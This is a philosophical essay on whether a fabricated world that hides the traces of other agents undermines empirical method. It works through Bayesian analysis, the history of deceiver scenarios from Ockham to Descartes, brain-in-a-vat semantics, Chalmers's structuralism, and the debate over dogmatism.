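# Whether a fabricated world can mislead an inquirer, and what that shows about empirical methods

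## The fabricated world and the argument built on it

A fabricated world is an environment whose observable contents an agent, the fabricator, has arranged so that those inside it form false beliefs. Philosophers have argued about such worlds since the Middle Ages, at first as a puzzle about what an all-powerful God could do, later through René Descartes's malicious demon, and now mostly through the brain in a vat, a brain that scientists keep alive and supply with artificial sensations. These cases trouble epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, because a person inside a fabricated world can observe patiently, reason correctly and still be wrong about something important. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against empirical method, the practice of settling questions by observation and test.

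An imagined inquirer has spent forty years surveying her world. She has walked its coasts, dug through its sediments, and built a telescope and a radio receiver. She wants to know whether there are any other agents, meaning beings that make plans and act on them. She knows what to look for because she leaves traces herself, such as ash, cut stumps, worn paths and radio noise. She finds no traces but her own. As far as she can discover, she arose as the plants and animals did, so her origin gives her no evidence of other agents either. She concludes that she is alone, but other agents do exist, and one of them has gone ahead of her the whole time, filling in quarries, grinding down ruins and blocking transmissions before they reach her antenna.

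Three hypotheses describe the situations she might be in:

- EMPTY: there are no other agents.
- POPULATED: there are other agents, and nobody has interfered with their traces.
- ERASED: there are other agents, and someone has removed their traces.

Her evidence tells heavily against POPULATED, and she settles on EMPTY. The truth is ERASED.

### How she reaches her conclusion

Probability theory can describe her reasoning precisely. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Her credence in a hypothesis before she accounts for an observation is her prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior. A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. People easily confuse likelihoods with posteriors. Radio silence may be nearly certain if nobody else exists, but it does not follow that she should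 be nearly certain nobody else exists after observing radio silence.

Bayes's rule connects these quantities. For a hypothesis H and an observation E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood and P(H | E) the posterior. To find P(E), she multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior and adds the results.

Suppose she begins with a credence of 0.5 in EMPTY and 0.5 in POPULATED, and has never thought of ERASED. She surveys a region and finds nothing. A blank survey is certain if EMPTY is true, but she gives it a probability of only 0.1 if POPULATED is true, because other people would probably have left something there. Her posterior for EMPTY is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. A blank survey of a second region raises it to about 0.99, if the same figures apply independently there. After forty years, her remaining doubt is tiny. The arithmetic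 and the likelihoods are sound, but the calculation omits ERASED, which also makes blank surveys certain.

Evidence underdetermines the choice between hypotheses when it fits more than one and does not settle which is true. Usually this is temporary. For example, a footprint may fit two suspects until someone finds a fingerprint. The underdetermination is permanent if the hypotheses are empirically equivalent, meaning they predict exactly the same observations for the inquirer. Whether EMPTY and ERASED are empirically equivalent depends on how thoroughly the fabricator works.

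### Kinds of fabrication

A fabricator can tamper with evidence by erasing, planting or filtering it. Erased evidence consists of traces that the fabricator has removed, such as a quarry turned into a grassy hollow before the inquirer could find it. Planted evidence consists of false traces. If an old hearth is too large to clear away, the fabricator might drop a charred tree across it so that the inquirer attributes the ash to lightning. Filtered evidence is true, but the fabricator has selected which parts of it the inquirer receives. Suppose she relies on an automatic listening station on a distant island, and the fabricator forwards only the recordings from hours when no one was transmitting. The static on them is genuine, so she would find no forgery however long she examined them.

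Fabrications also differ in reach. In a total fabrication, the fabricator controls everything the inquirer can observe. In a partial one, the fabricator misses some of the observable evidence, for example by cleaning up the land but overlooking the wrecks on the seabed. An inquirer who never dives will be just as wrong as under a total fabrication, but she could have discovered her mistake.

Fabricators can also differ in when they act. A fixed fabricator arranges the world once and leaves it alone, and so has to foresee every test the inquirer will ever make. A responsive fabricator watches the inquirer and chooses later evidence in reaction to her beliefs and tests. If she starts work on a receiver for a new band of radio waves, for example, the fabricator silences that band before she switches the receiver on. This requires foreseeing only her next test, but the fabricator has to stay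 and watch.

### The argument

Someone who thinks the inquirer's error discredits her method could argue as follows.

1. A fabricator can give the inquirer exactly the observations she would have if she were alone.
2. A competent inquirer with those observations would conclude that she is alone.
3. That conclusion is false.
4. So correct use of empirical method can lead to lasting error.
5. A method that can do this is defective.

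The case is constructed so that premise 3 is true. Step 4 follows from premises 1, 2 and 3, provided that premise 1 covers every observation she will ever make. If it covered only the first forty years, the error might not last. That leaves premises 1, 2 and 5 to argue about.

The word "can" in premise 1 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the premise means only that the story contains no contradiction, which is easy to defend. On the strong reading, it means that some agent could do this under actual physical laws, with limited energy and limited knowledge of what the inquirer will think of next, which is harder to defend. The argument as it stands needs only the weak reading, but anyone who worries that real astronomers or historians are in the inquirer's position needs the strong one.

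One objection to premise 2 is that a competent inquirer would be more cautious. She might conclude only that there are no agents whose traces she can detect, or she might keep some credence in ERASED. Then she would make a smaller mistake or none. But an inquirer in a world that really is empty has the same observations, so the same caution would keep her from the true conclusion that there are no agents.

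The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which fallibilists reject. They hold that one can know or justifiably believe something without having ruled out every possibility of error. For them, the intermediate conclusion, 4, is unsurprising, because a method that could not go wrong in any conceivable world could establish almost nothing outside logic. A defender of premise 5 can reply that the problem goes beyond ordinary fallibility. People trust empirical methods largely because they expect further observation to correct mistakes eventually, but in this case it only reinforces the mistake. This reply shows how the case differs from ordinary error, but it is less clear that the difference is a defect in the methods, since calling a method defective normally implies that a better one was available.

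The argument resembles a more familiar one for scepticism, the position that people do not know most of what they think they know. Leitz (2022), in *The Genealogy of Demonology*, a history of the subject, defines a demon scenario by two features. Some broad or important class of things that are presumably true in the real world is false in the scenario, and no evidence distinguishes the scenario from the real world. Three claims then come into conflict:

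- Nobody can know that she is not in a demon scenario.
- Anyone who knows one thing, recognizes that it entails another and believes the other on that basis knows the other too.
- People know ordinary things, for instance that they have hands.

Having hands entails not being a bodiless victim of the demon, so a person who knew they had hands could come to know they were not such a victim. This contradicts the first claim in the list. The sceptic avoids the contradiction by denying that we have ordinary knowledge. Few philosophers take this view. Leitz cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 5% of respondents were sceptics.

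The sceptic argues that people's beliefs may all be true and still not amount to knowledge, whereas the five-premise argument starts from someone's false belief and is meant to show that the method that produced it is at fault. The five-premise argument doesn't use the principle about entailment, so philosophers who answer the sceptic by rejecting that principle still need a separate answer to this argument. Premise 5 would not follow even if the sceptic were right, because a method that falls short of giving knowledge may still be the most sensible one to use.

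### From divine deception to the brain in a vat

Ancient sceptics mostly argued from illusions, dreams and madness. These support scepticism less well than they seem to, because a straight oar that looks bent in water still feels straight, and dreamers wake up. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, went further by imagining that all of waking life might be a dream that ends at death. He extended his doubts from the senses to reason, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Skepticism* (2009), he lived as a sceptic for almost two months until, as he told it, God cured him.

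In Latin Europe the idea of a flawless deception grew out of theology. In 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned 219 propositions as heretical, among them views that denied God's omnipotence. The condemnation gave sceptical doubt a new source, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the irony that Henry of Ghent, who helped draw up the list, firmly opposed scepticism. After the condemnation, theologians generally accepted that God can cause directly whatever he ordinarily causes through created things. A tree ordinarily causes the sight of a tree, so God could destroy the tree and preserve the sight of it.

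William of Ockham, who taught at Oxford in the early fourteenth century, worked through this case in detail. Leitz points out that Ockham's principles also allow the reverse, in which God could leave the tree standing, prevent it from causing any perception, and put the conviction that no tree is there into the onlooker's mind. This is the closest medieval case to ERASED, in which a thing exists but all its effects on the observer are blocked. The difference that matters for premise 2 is that God gives the onlooker the false belief directly, whereas the inquirer infers hers from what she sees.

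Ockham and his colleagues were not sceptics. Ockham held that God's power, considered in the abstract, included deception of this kind, but that God's actual will excluded it. Adam Wodeham used the possibility against Ockham to show that judgements of the senses are not absolutely certain. Another Oxford theologian, William Crathorn, gave the example of the circle of fire that people see when someone whirls a torch at night. He held that God could preserve that circle in a person's head for a year, with nothing of the kind outside. Crathorn restored trust in the senses by arguing that a good God would not lead a multitude of people into error.

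All of this concerned perception, but in Paris, Nicholas of Autrecourt extended the idea to thought itself. His colleague Bernard of Arezzo accepted that God could make someone see things that do not exist. Autrecourt argued that Bernard could then be certain of nothing, including external objects, his own acts of seeing and hearing, and whether any proposition is true. He meant this as a refutation of Bernard. Leitz nevertheless finds in it a more radical deception than any before it, because it leaves the victim no reasoning to fall back on.

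Demons had narrower powers. Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that they could cause hallucinations and dreamlike states by acting on the vapours of the human body. They could not deceive anyone about mathematics or about whether an external world exists.

Both traditions meet in Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). The First Meditation contains two deceivers. One is an all-powerful God who might have arranged that there is no earth or sky, while giving Descartes the perception of both, and who might also make him go wrong whenever he adds two and three. The other is a demon who has "employed all his artifice to deceive me". Descartes lists the demon's illusions as sky, air, earth, colours, figures, sounds, and his own hands and eyes, but does not include arithmetic. Many readers have taken the demon to be the same hypothesis under a more pious name. Leitz argues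 that Descartes left arithmetic out deliberately and that the demon has the limits Aquinas set. If so, the deceiving God controls perception and reasoning, while the demon controls perception and, from the opening of the Second Meditation, memory. Descartes believed in neither deceiver. He wanted a doubt strong enough to loosen his trust in the senses, and sceptics took up the demon for their own purposes only after him.

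Later versions placed the deception in the world rather than in the mind. The English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse published *Omphalos* in 1857 to reconcile geology with creation. He argued that any organism God created fully formed would bear the marks of a past it never had. A botanist who examined a tree fern a minute after its creation would count the scars of fallen fronds and put its age at thirty years or more. The Spectator's review of January 1858 picked out the case of a physiologist who examines the newly created Adam and judges him "from twenty-five to thirty years" old. Gosse suggested that rock strata and fossils might be marks of the same kind.

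In Gosse's world, only the records mislead the botanist, whose eyesight, memory and logic all work properly. Gosse denied that God intended any deceit, arguing that a tree without rings or a fern without scars would not be a tree or a fern, so his world is misleading but not fabricated in the strict sense. He allowed one way to learn the truth, which was to hear from a witness who had been there at the start. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in a passage quoted in a review in The Aquila Report, called the theory "the classical example of an utterly untestable notion", because the world looks the same whether or not past events produced the marks.

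Russell (1921) included memories as well as records in a thought experiment in *The Analysis of Mind*. He observed that logic does not exclude the hypothesis that the world came into being five minutes ago, with a population that "remembered" a wholly unreal past. No event at one time logically requires an event at another, so nothing that happens now or later could disprove the hypothesis. Russell's world has no deceiver, and he did not propose it seriously. He called such hypotheses logically tenable but uninteresting, and used this one to show that a memory belief is a present occurrence that could exist even if the remembered event had never happened.

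The brain in a vat is a technical version of the demon. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described a case with a brain surgeon and a computer in 1973, and Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in 1981, though he aimed to show that the supposition refutes itself. In Leitz's version, researchers a century from now stimulate brains to give them all the experiences of a graduate student of the 2020s, along with false memories and the mistaken belief that their senses are working normally. Part of the story's appeal is that surgeons can already do something similar on a small scale. Electrical stimulation of one patient's brain made him see a train station in his neighbourhood. Some philosophers reply that a lifelong inhabitant of such a simulation would have mostly true beliefs about the world she lives in. Astronomy has a similar idea, the planetarium hypothesis, in which an advanced civilization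 shows humanity an artificially empty sky.

The inquirer's situation is closer to that of Gosse's botanist than to that of Descartes's meditator. Her fabricator controls records and signals, but not her senses, memory or reasoning. The mountains she maps and the static on her receiver are real. This makes her a harder case for a defender of empirical method than the brain in a vat, because nobody can blame her mistake on faulty eyes or an implanted memory. It also means that much of what she believes may be true.

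## Which of the inquirer's beliefs would be false

Premise 3 needs testing, even though the inquirer is wrong by construction to think she is alone, because some philosophers hold that even a lifelong brain in a vat has mostly true beliefs. If their reasoning also covered the belief that there are no other agents, premise 3 would be false and the argument would fail. Their work also helps to determine how many of her other beliefs, such as those about the trees and stones she has studied, are false.

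### What a brain in a vat can think

Hilary Putnam's argument starts from semantic externalism, the view that what a person's words refer to depends partly on her surroundings. Putnam supported this view in 1975 with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Oscar, on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth called Toscar. Neither knows any chemistry. Each points at a glass and says "That is water." Putnam judged that Oscar's word applies only to H2O and Toscar's only to XYZ, so both speak truly, although their internal states are alike.

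In 1981 Putnam turned to a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, stimulated by automatic machinery that came together by cosmic coincidence. This brain has never had any contact with trees, brains or vats, or with anyone who has, so its words "tree", "brain" and "vat" cannot refer to them. If the words refer to anything, it may be to the parts of the machine's program that give the brain its experiences of trees, brains and vats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* gives a short version of the argument that follows:

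- (A) A lifelong brain in a vat could not use the word "brain" for actual brains.
- (B) I do use the word for actual brains.
- (C) So I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this works. Anthony Brueckner objected that a person who doesn't know whether she is in a vat has no right to assume B. David Christensen replied that B is true in whichever language she speaks, so she doesn't need to find out which one it is. But if she can say this about her own word without knowing where she is, it is unclear why she should accept A, since she could equally say that "brain" would refer to brains if she were in a vat. Thomas Nagel thought the sceptic could reword the doubt to say that she may lack the right concepts: "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am."

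Another idea challenges Premise 3 more directly. David Chalmers notes in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* that Putnam gave it only a paragraph. If the brain's word "tree" refers to part of the program, the brain is right when it thinks "There is a tree in front of me", because that part of the program is running. Most of its everyday beliefs would be true in the same way.

This reasoning applies only to someone who has spent her whole life in the vat. Suppose instead that scientists moved a woman's brain into a vat last night. She has used her words to refer to real trees and real hands for decades, and they would keep those meanings for at least days, perhaps much longer. When she thinks this morning that she has hands, she is wrong. Putnam's argument cannot exclude this case, because she means the same things by "brain" and "vat" as her captors do. Some philosophers, including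 Putnam, dismiss the case because nobody has the medical technology. Thorpe argues in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument* that recent envatment does not give the sceptic what she needs, but even if that is right, the woman's belief that she has hands is still false.

The inquirer has lived among real trees and stones, so her words for them have their ordinary meanings. Under Putnam's theory, they therefore have no unusual meanings that could make her false beliefs true. She can also think that someone has removed the traces of other agents, and that thought would be true.

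### Trees made of data

Chalmers agrees that the lifelong victim of a simulation has mostly true beliefs, but he thinks semantic externalism gives weak support for this. A word does not refer to a thing merely because the thing causes people to use it. Chemists once said "phlogiston" in response to a real chemical process, but the word referred to nothing. The victim's word "tree" might also refer to nothing.

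Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that a person who learned that she had always lived in a simulation should still believe in tables, but should conclude that they consist of bits. He compares her to people who learn quantum mechanics and revise their ideas of what tables are made of without giving up their belief in them. Chalmers (2022), in *Reality+*, calls simulated tables and chairs digital objects and counts them as perfectly real.

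Structuralism is his explanation of why this is so. It is the view that claims about the physical world are equivalent to claims about structure, meaning roughly the pattern of causes and effects that connects things with each other and with experience. The method for translating physical claims into structural ones goes back to Frank Ramsey. Take a complete theory that mentions charge and write it as T(charge). Then replace the word with a variable:

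∃φ T(φ)

Translated this way, a statement about charge becomes "there is a property φ that does everything the theory ascribes to charge." A structuralist holds that the two statements have the same content, because "charge" only ever meant the property that does those things. Once mass, space and time are translated too, the theory contains only logic, mathematics, terms for experiences, and a few words such as "cause" and "law". The causal words have to stay because, without further restrictions, the translated theory would be almost empty. Max Newman and Rudolf Carnap independently noticed in the 1920s that any world with the right number of things in it satisfies a purely mathematical description.

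Chalmers then argues in three steps:

1. Every physical claim is equivalent to some structural claim.
2. If the structural equivalent of a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a simulation that models that world in full.
3. So every positive physical claim that is true in the ordinary world is true in the simulation.

The second step relies on the structure of a full simulation, in which the computer holds a data structure for each object in the ordinary world. These data structures affect one another, and the experiences of the people inside, in the same pattern as the objects do. "There are trees" is true in the simulation because some of the data structures play the causal role of trees. Chalmers concedes that the argument fails if a person's experiences arise at random and merely happen to be orderly, since nothing would then have the required structure.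 He thinks the person can reject that possibility because it leaves the order in her experience unexplained.

*On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat* (Helton 2023) uses the example of a train to contrast the two approaches. An externalist says that "I am on a train" is true in the brain's own language, where "train" means something different from the English word. A structuralist can say that the brain is on a train in the English sense, because the English word applies to whatever runs on tracks and carries passengers.

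### Whether space is more than structure

The main objection to structuralism is that people seem to know what it is for something to be square or three metres away, not merely that some property causes the corresponding experiences. Terry Horgan holds that people are directly acquainted with spatial relations. A brain in a vat ascribes these relations to the things it seems to see, but nothing in the computer has these relations, so most of the brain's beliefs about its surroundings are false.

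Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a set of replies published in 2024, answers by comparing space with colour. An apple looks as if its skin had a primitive quality of redness. Scientists have found no such quality, only complex physical properties that cause experiences of red, but people are still right to say that apples are red. Space also differs from how it looks. It seems Euclidean and the same for everyone, but in relativity distances depend on the frame of reference, and space may not even be fundamental. If ordinary beliefs about distance required space to be as it looks, they would be false outside simulations too, and nobody would be six feet tall. Chalmers concludes that these beliefs require only something that plays the role of space in movement, in how nearby things affect each other, and in perception, and a simulation can contain such a thing.

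Christopher Peacocke tests this with a world that has two dimensions of space. Sounds there can change pitch, and they affect each other only when they are close in pitch. Pitch therefore does much of what a third dimension would do, but it seems wrong to call it one. Chalmers replies that if pitch had also always produced people's experiences of height, they would say they had discovered what height consists of. He is less sure what to say if pitch played no part in spatial perception.

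Horgan could still hold that space as people experience it never had to be Euclidean or fundamental, which would weaken the comparison with colour. Chalmers allows some room for this view but finds it hard to reconcile with relativity. The inquirer can leave the question open, because her trees stand in space in whatever sense anyone else's do.

### Positive and negative conclusions

Chalmers restricts his argument to positive claims, which he defines as claims that could not be true in an empty world. "There is a tree" is positive, but "there are no unicorns" is not, because it would be true if nothing existed. He needs the restriction because a simulated world contains more than the world it copies, including a computer and whatever lies around it. Adding things to a world cannot make "there is a tree" false if the tree stays where it is, but it can falsify a claim that nothing else exists.

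Chalmers grants that this leaves a "genuine skeptical issue" about how anyone knows that the world contains nothing beyond what people find in it. He had already noted in 2003 that the inhabitants of a simulation may think their universe is all of reality when there are beings outside it whom they can never see. He does not think this damages his reply to the sceptic, partly because the same worry arises without any simulation, since cosmologists seriously consider universes beyond our own.

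Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Are we living in a computer simulation?* applies the distinction to methods of inquiry. He is not convinced by Chalmers, but he argues that even if Chalmers is right, only the methods for reaching positive conclusions would be fairly reliable in a simulation. Methods for reaching negative conclusions (that there are no extra things, structure or layers of reality) would still be unreliable. Schwarz takes this as a reason to give such scenarios very low credence from the start.

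The inquirer's belief that there are no other agents is a negative conclusion, so Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think it is true. She could fully accept structuralism and still be wrong about whether other agents exist, which is the one thing she set out to learn.

A belief can be negative without containing the word "not". "This hollow is natural", for example, implies that nobody dug the hollow. The inquirer's mistake about other agents therefore makes some of her explanations false too. If she attributes a filled-in quarry to erosion, her map correctly shows where the hollow is, but her account of how it formed is false.

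### Four of her beliefs

"This is a tree" is true in the inquirer's world, because she is looking at an ordinary tree. A fabricator could make it false by setting up a plastic tree among the living ones. Putnam argued that people could discover that cats are automata, and that the word "cat" would then have applied to automata all along. By the same reasoning, if every tree she had ever seen were a machine, her word "tree" would apply to the machines, and she would be right that this is a tree but wrong that it is alive. If she had spent her whole life in a simulation, her belief that this is a tree would be true according to Chalmers and on the reading Putnam suggested, but false according to Horgan. If she had entered the simulation only yesterday, the belief would be false on all three views.

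"This stone is old" is also true in her world, since clearing away ruins does not change the age of the stones. It would be false if the fabricator had made the stone last year and weathered it artificially, or had made the whole world last year, as in a fabricated version of Russell's hypothesis. Chalmers judged in 2003 that people in a newly created simulation would have mostly true beliefs about the present and many false ones about the past. The inquirer distinguishes being old from looking old, and would stop calling the stone old if she learned that someone had made it last year. This counts against an externalist who might defend her belief as true by saying that "old" refers to the weathered look that prompts her to use the word.

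The belief about the stone is positive, so positive beliefs can be false in a fabricated world too. Chalmers's argument applies to them only where the fabricator has supplied the structure that makes them true, and here that structure includes a past. If the builders of a simulation started it at the Big Bang and let it run, the stone would really be old. In his later work on structuralism, Chalmers is inclined to go further, saying that many beliefs of a newly created person would be true because of the model her creators used to produce her memories. He does not say whether beliefs about the ages of stones are among them. It is hard to see how they could be if the creators only worked out what a past would have looked like, since that would produce evidence of age without making the stone old.

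The inquirer has never met anyone in the story so far. Suppose the fabricator now sends a lifelike puppet over the hill, and she talks to it every evening. Her beliefs about its height and walk are true, but her belief "That figure is a person" is false, because the puppet has no mind. Putnam's theory is unlikely to make her word "person" apply to the puppet. Chalmers points out that doubles on different planets could easily use "water" for different things, but that it is much harder to construct such a case for "person". The inquirer also has herself as an example of a real person.

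If the inquirer takes a puppet for a person, structuralism does not make that belief true either. Chalmers is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness, and he accepts that his view does little to rule out zombies, beings that behave like people but have no experiences. Helton argues that adding functionalism does not solve the problem. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Fear, for example, is whatever danger causes and makes people run. On plausible versions of functionalism, the role of fear includes its effects on other mental states, and outward behaviour does not guarantee that anything has those effects. Helton adds that many beliefs about politics, religion and art depend on there being other minds. In a village of puppets, the inquirer could watch what looked like an election and wrongly believe that people had voted.

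If the fabricator is speaking through the puppet, the inquirer is wrong about the figure but right that she is not alone. She is right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

"I am alone" is false in ERASED on both Putnam's theory and Chalmers's. If the meaning of the inquirer's word "agent" depends on examples, she is one herself, and the fabricator is another being of the same sort. If it depends on playing a role, the fabricator plays that role whenever he fills in a quarry. Even in a lifelong simulation, externalism could make only a related belief true. Her words "the universe" might refer to the simulated space, in which case "there is nobody else in the universe" could be true, but she wanted to know whether there was anybody else at all.

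A more radical defence of her belief comes from O. K. Bouwsma, who argued in 1949 that an illusion nobody could ever discover is not an illusion. The demon in his example can tell real flowers from false ones only through a sense that humans lack, and Bouwsma held that people do not use the word "illusion" for differences that only such a sense could detect. Chalmers replies that the idea of an undiscoverable illusion makes perfect sense. Bouwsma's argument also fits the inquirer's case poorly, because her fabricator needs no special sense to know that she is not alone, and she would know it too if he stepped out from behind a hill.

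The inquirer's belief that she is alone is false even if the fabricator is the only other agent, there were never any cities or transmitters, and the only traces he has had to remove are his own footprints. Descartes observed that a demon could not deceive him into wrongly believing that he exists, because deception requires someone to deceive. Deception also requires a deceiver, so if someone is deceiving the inquirer into believing that she is alone, her belief is false. This argument does not help her discover the fabricator, because it assumes that he exists.

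Her belief that she is alone could be true in a misleading world that had no living fabricator. Putnam's vat is one example if it holds only one brain, because its machinery came about by coincidence and nobody runs it. A fixed fabricator might also arrange the world, stop intervening and die. If no one else were left, she would be right that she is alone and wrong only if she believed that she always had been.

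## Why observation cannot tell an empty world from an erased one

The inquirer is wrong to think she is alone, but her evidence could still favour that conclusion. Her original calculation could not show whether it did, because it left out ERASED. A calculation that includes ERASED can show how strongly her blank surveys support EMPTY and whether they count against ERASED at all.

### The calculation with three hypotheses

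Suppose that before her first survey she has a credence of 0.90 in POPULATED, 0.09 in EMPTY and 0.01 in ERASED. These numbers are only illustrative, and it is hard to say what credence ERASED deserves. She surveys three regions and finds no trace of anyone. She still thinks a single blank region has a probability of 0.1 if POPULATED is true, so three independent ones have a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. If EMPTY or ERASED is true, she is certain to find nothing.

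| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of no trace | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPULATED | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.9% |
| EMPTY | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 89.2% |
| ERASED | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9% |

The products add up to 0.1009, which is the overall probability of finding nothing.

The surveys have almost eliminated POPULATED, and her credence that she is alone has risen from 9% to 89%. But her credence in ERASED has also risen about tenfold. EMPTY was nine times as probable as ERASED before she looked, and it still is. Dividing Bayes's rule for one hypothesis by Bayes's rule for the other shows why, with E standing for the observation that there is no trace:

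P(EMPTY | E) / P(ERASED | E) = [P(E | EMPTY) / P(E | ERASED)] × [P(EMPTY) / P(ERASED)] = 1 × 9

An observation can change the ratio between two hypotheses only if one makes it more probable than the other does, so more surveys of the same kind will not help her tell EMPTY from ERASED. Three more blank regions would bring POPULATED below 0.001%, while EMPTY would approach 90% and ERASED 10%. Another forty years of blank surveys would not raise EMPTY above 90%. Before she thought of ERASED, two blank regions were enough to raise her confidence in EMPTY to 99%.

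The same result is easier to see in whole numbers. Suppose that of 10,000 inquirers, 9,000 live in populated worlds, 900 in empty worlds and 100 in erased ones. Everyone in the empty and erased worlds finds nothing, and so do 9 unlucky inquirers in the populated worlds. If all 1,009 conclude that they are alone, 900 are right and 109 are wrong. The 100 in erased worlds have the same field notes as the 900 in empty ones, so they could not identify themselves even if all 1,009 compared notes.

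The ratio stays fixed only if the fabrication is total. If the fabricator might have missed some traces, continued observation slowly helps to tell EMPTY from ERASED. Suppose that under ERASED each region has a one in ten chance of containing a trace he missed. Ten blank regions would then have a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and EMPTY would become about 26 times as probable as ERASED.

### Hypotheses that entail the evidence

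The result does not depend on the particular numbers. If a hypothesis H entails an observation E, then P(E | H) is 1, and Bayes's rule reduces to

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

Since P(E) is at most 1, observing E cannot lower the probability of any hypothesis that entails it. Observing E raises that probability unless E was already certain or the hypothesis had a prior probability of zero.

*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives an example without a deceiver, in which a table may be red or white and the light on it may also be red or white. When the table looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the probability that it is a white table under a red light also rises, from 0.167 to 0.25. Both can rise because the observation rules out a white table in white light. In the inquirer's case, POPULATED loses most of its probability to EMPTY and ERASED.

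Philosophers have used this reasoning against dogmatism, a view about perception associated with James Pryor. Dogmatists hold that if something looks like a hand, a person is justified in believing it is a hand as long as she has no reason to suspect a trick. She does not first need a reason to think that there is no trick. White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that she does. He imagines that someone has amputated his hands and replaced them with plastic replicas. This hypothesis entails that he will seem to see hands, so seeming to see them cannot make it less probable. Real hands are not replicas, so the probability that he has real hands can never exceed the probability that he doesn't have replicas. Putting these together gives

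P(real hands | E) ≤ P(no replicas | E) ≤ P(no replicas)

If he ends up 99% confident that he has hands, he must have been at least 99% confident beforehand that he was not looking at replicas. White concludes that the experience justifies his belief only if he has independent justification for rejecting the alternatives. White adds that a person can have this justification without ever having considered the alternatives. So the inquirer may have had justification for rejecting ERASED even though she never thought of it.

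Jehle and Weatherson (2012) point out in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* that the difficulty affects some reliabilists as well as dogmatists. These reliabilists think that people with generally reliable eyesight can learn from what they see without any prior reason to trust their eyesight.

One reply is to separate justification from probability. According to Martin Smith, the tension becomes a contradiction when we add the principle that evidence that gives someone justification for a belief cannot lower the belief's probability. He has defended a view on which this principle can fail. *On having no reason* makes a related point with the example of a player who knows nothing about a card game and spreads her credence evenly over the possible outcomes. She later learns how the game works and finds that the correct odds match her credences. Her credences stay the same, but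 she now has a reason for them that she lacked before, so a theory that identifies reasons only by changes in credence is incomplete.

Other replies change the formal framework. Jehle and Weatherson suggest that a dogmatist could adopt intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a law. The standard probability rules rely on that law. Weatherson (2014) argues in *Probability and Scepticism* that anyone who thinks people know from experience that they are not brains in vats must deny that all learning follows conditionalisation. Under this rule, a person who learns E should replace her credence in H with P(H | E).

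These replies offer the inquirer little help. Dogmatism is about what a person can learn simply by looking. The inquirer can see that a valley contains no houses, but she has to infer from thousands of observations that there is nobody anywhere. Even if perception doesn't need a reason for preferring EMPTY to its rivals, this inference does. Her surveys give her a reason to prefer EMPTY to POPULATED, but her only reason to prefer it to ERASED is whatever made ERASED improbable before the surveys.

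### Whether ERASED predicts what she sees

All of this assumed that ERASED makes a blank survey certain. Okasha (2022), in *Scepticism, Evidential Holism, and the Logic of Demonic Deception*, challenges such assumptions. Sceptics design their hypotheses to fit a person's evidence exactly, but they ignore the background beliefs needed to connect a hypothesis with evidence. Evidential holism is the view, familiar from the philosophy of science, that evidence tests a hypothesis together with such beliefs. For example, an astronomer cannot derive a planet's position from the law of gravity alone, since she also needs the masses and positions of nearby bodies.

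Okasha applies the point to sceptical arguments from underdetermination and to those that rely on the principle about entailment, like the one about having hands. He thinks both kinds, as philosophers usually state them, overlook background beliefs. In the preprint he left open whether sceptics could repair the arguments, but in the version *Noûs* published in 2024 he concludes that there is no simple way to do it.

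The objection clearly applies to ERASED as it stands. "There are other agents, and someone has removed their traces" does not entail that the inquirer will find nothing. The fabricator must also have reached every place before the inquirer and known what she would recognize as a trace. EMPTY needs an added assumption too, because a blank survey is certain in an empty world only if nothing natural there looks like a worn path or sounds like a transmission.

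Background beliefs can change the numbers considerably. Suppose she thinks that half of all fabricators are thorough and that the other half are careless, with only a 0.1 probability of leaving a blank survey. The likelihood of finding nothing under ERASED is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. Her posterior for ERASED is 5.7% instead of 9.9%, and EMPTY is now about 16 times as probable as ERASED, up from 9. Her surveys now count against ERASED relative to EMPTY because they would probably have found something if the fabricator had been careless.

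A defender of the original argument can add the missing assumptions to the hypothesis. The narrower hypothesis is that someone has removed every trace the inquirer would have noticed, always before she could notice it. This does entail that she finds nothing, so the theorem applies, but it is less probable than the original. If half of fabricators are thorough, its prior is 0.005, and EMPTY is 18 times as probable both before and after the surveys.

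This repair works better for the inquirer than it would for a brain in a vat. Someone who supposes that she is a brain in a vat has to set aside most of her beliefs about brains, computers and scientists, because she learned them through the senses she now doubts. She then has little basis for working out what such a brain would experience. She could stipulate that the scientists give the brain exactly her experiences, but the hypothesis would then repeat her evidence without explaining it. The inquirer can keep nearly all her beliefs about rocks, fire and radio while she considers ERASED, because her fabricator uses the same physics that she does. She can therefore work out that a sufficiently thorough fabricator would leave her with a blank map.

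Okasha's objection therefore undermines the claim that ERASED automatically fits the inquirer's evidence. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only hypotheses that entail the evidence, and a hypothesis about a thorough enough fabricator does entail it. The inquirer cannot lower the probability of that hypothesis by finding nothing, however many places she searches.

### Evidence that someone has selected

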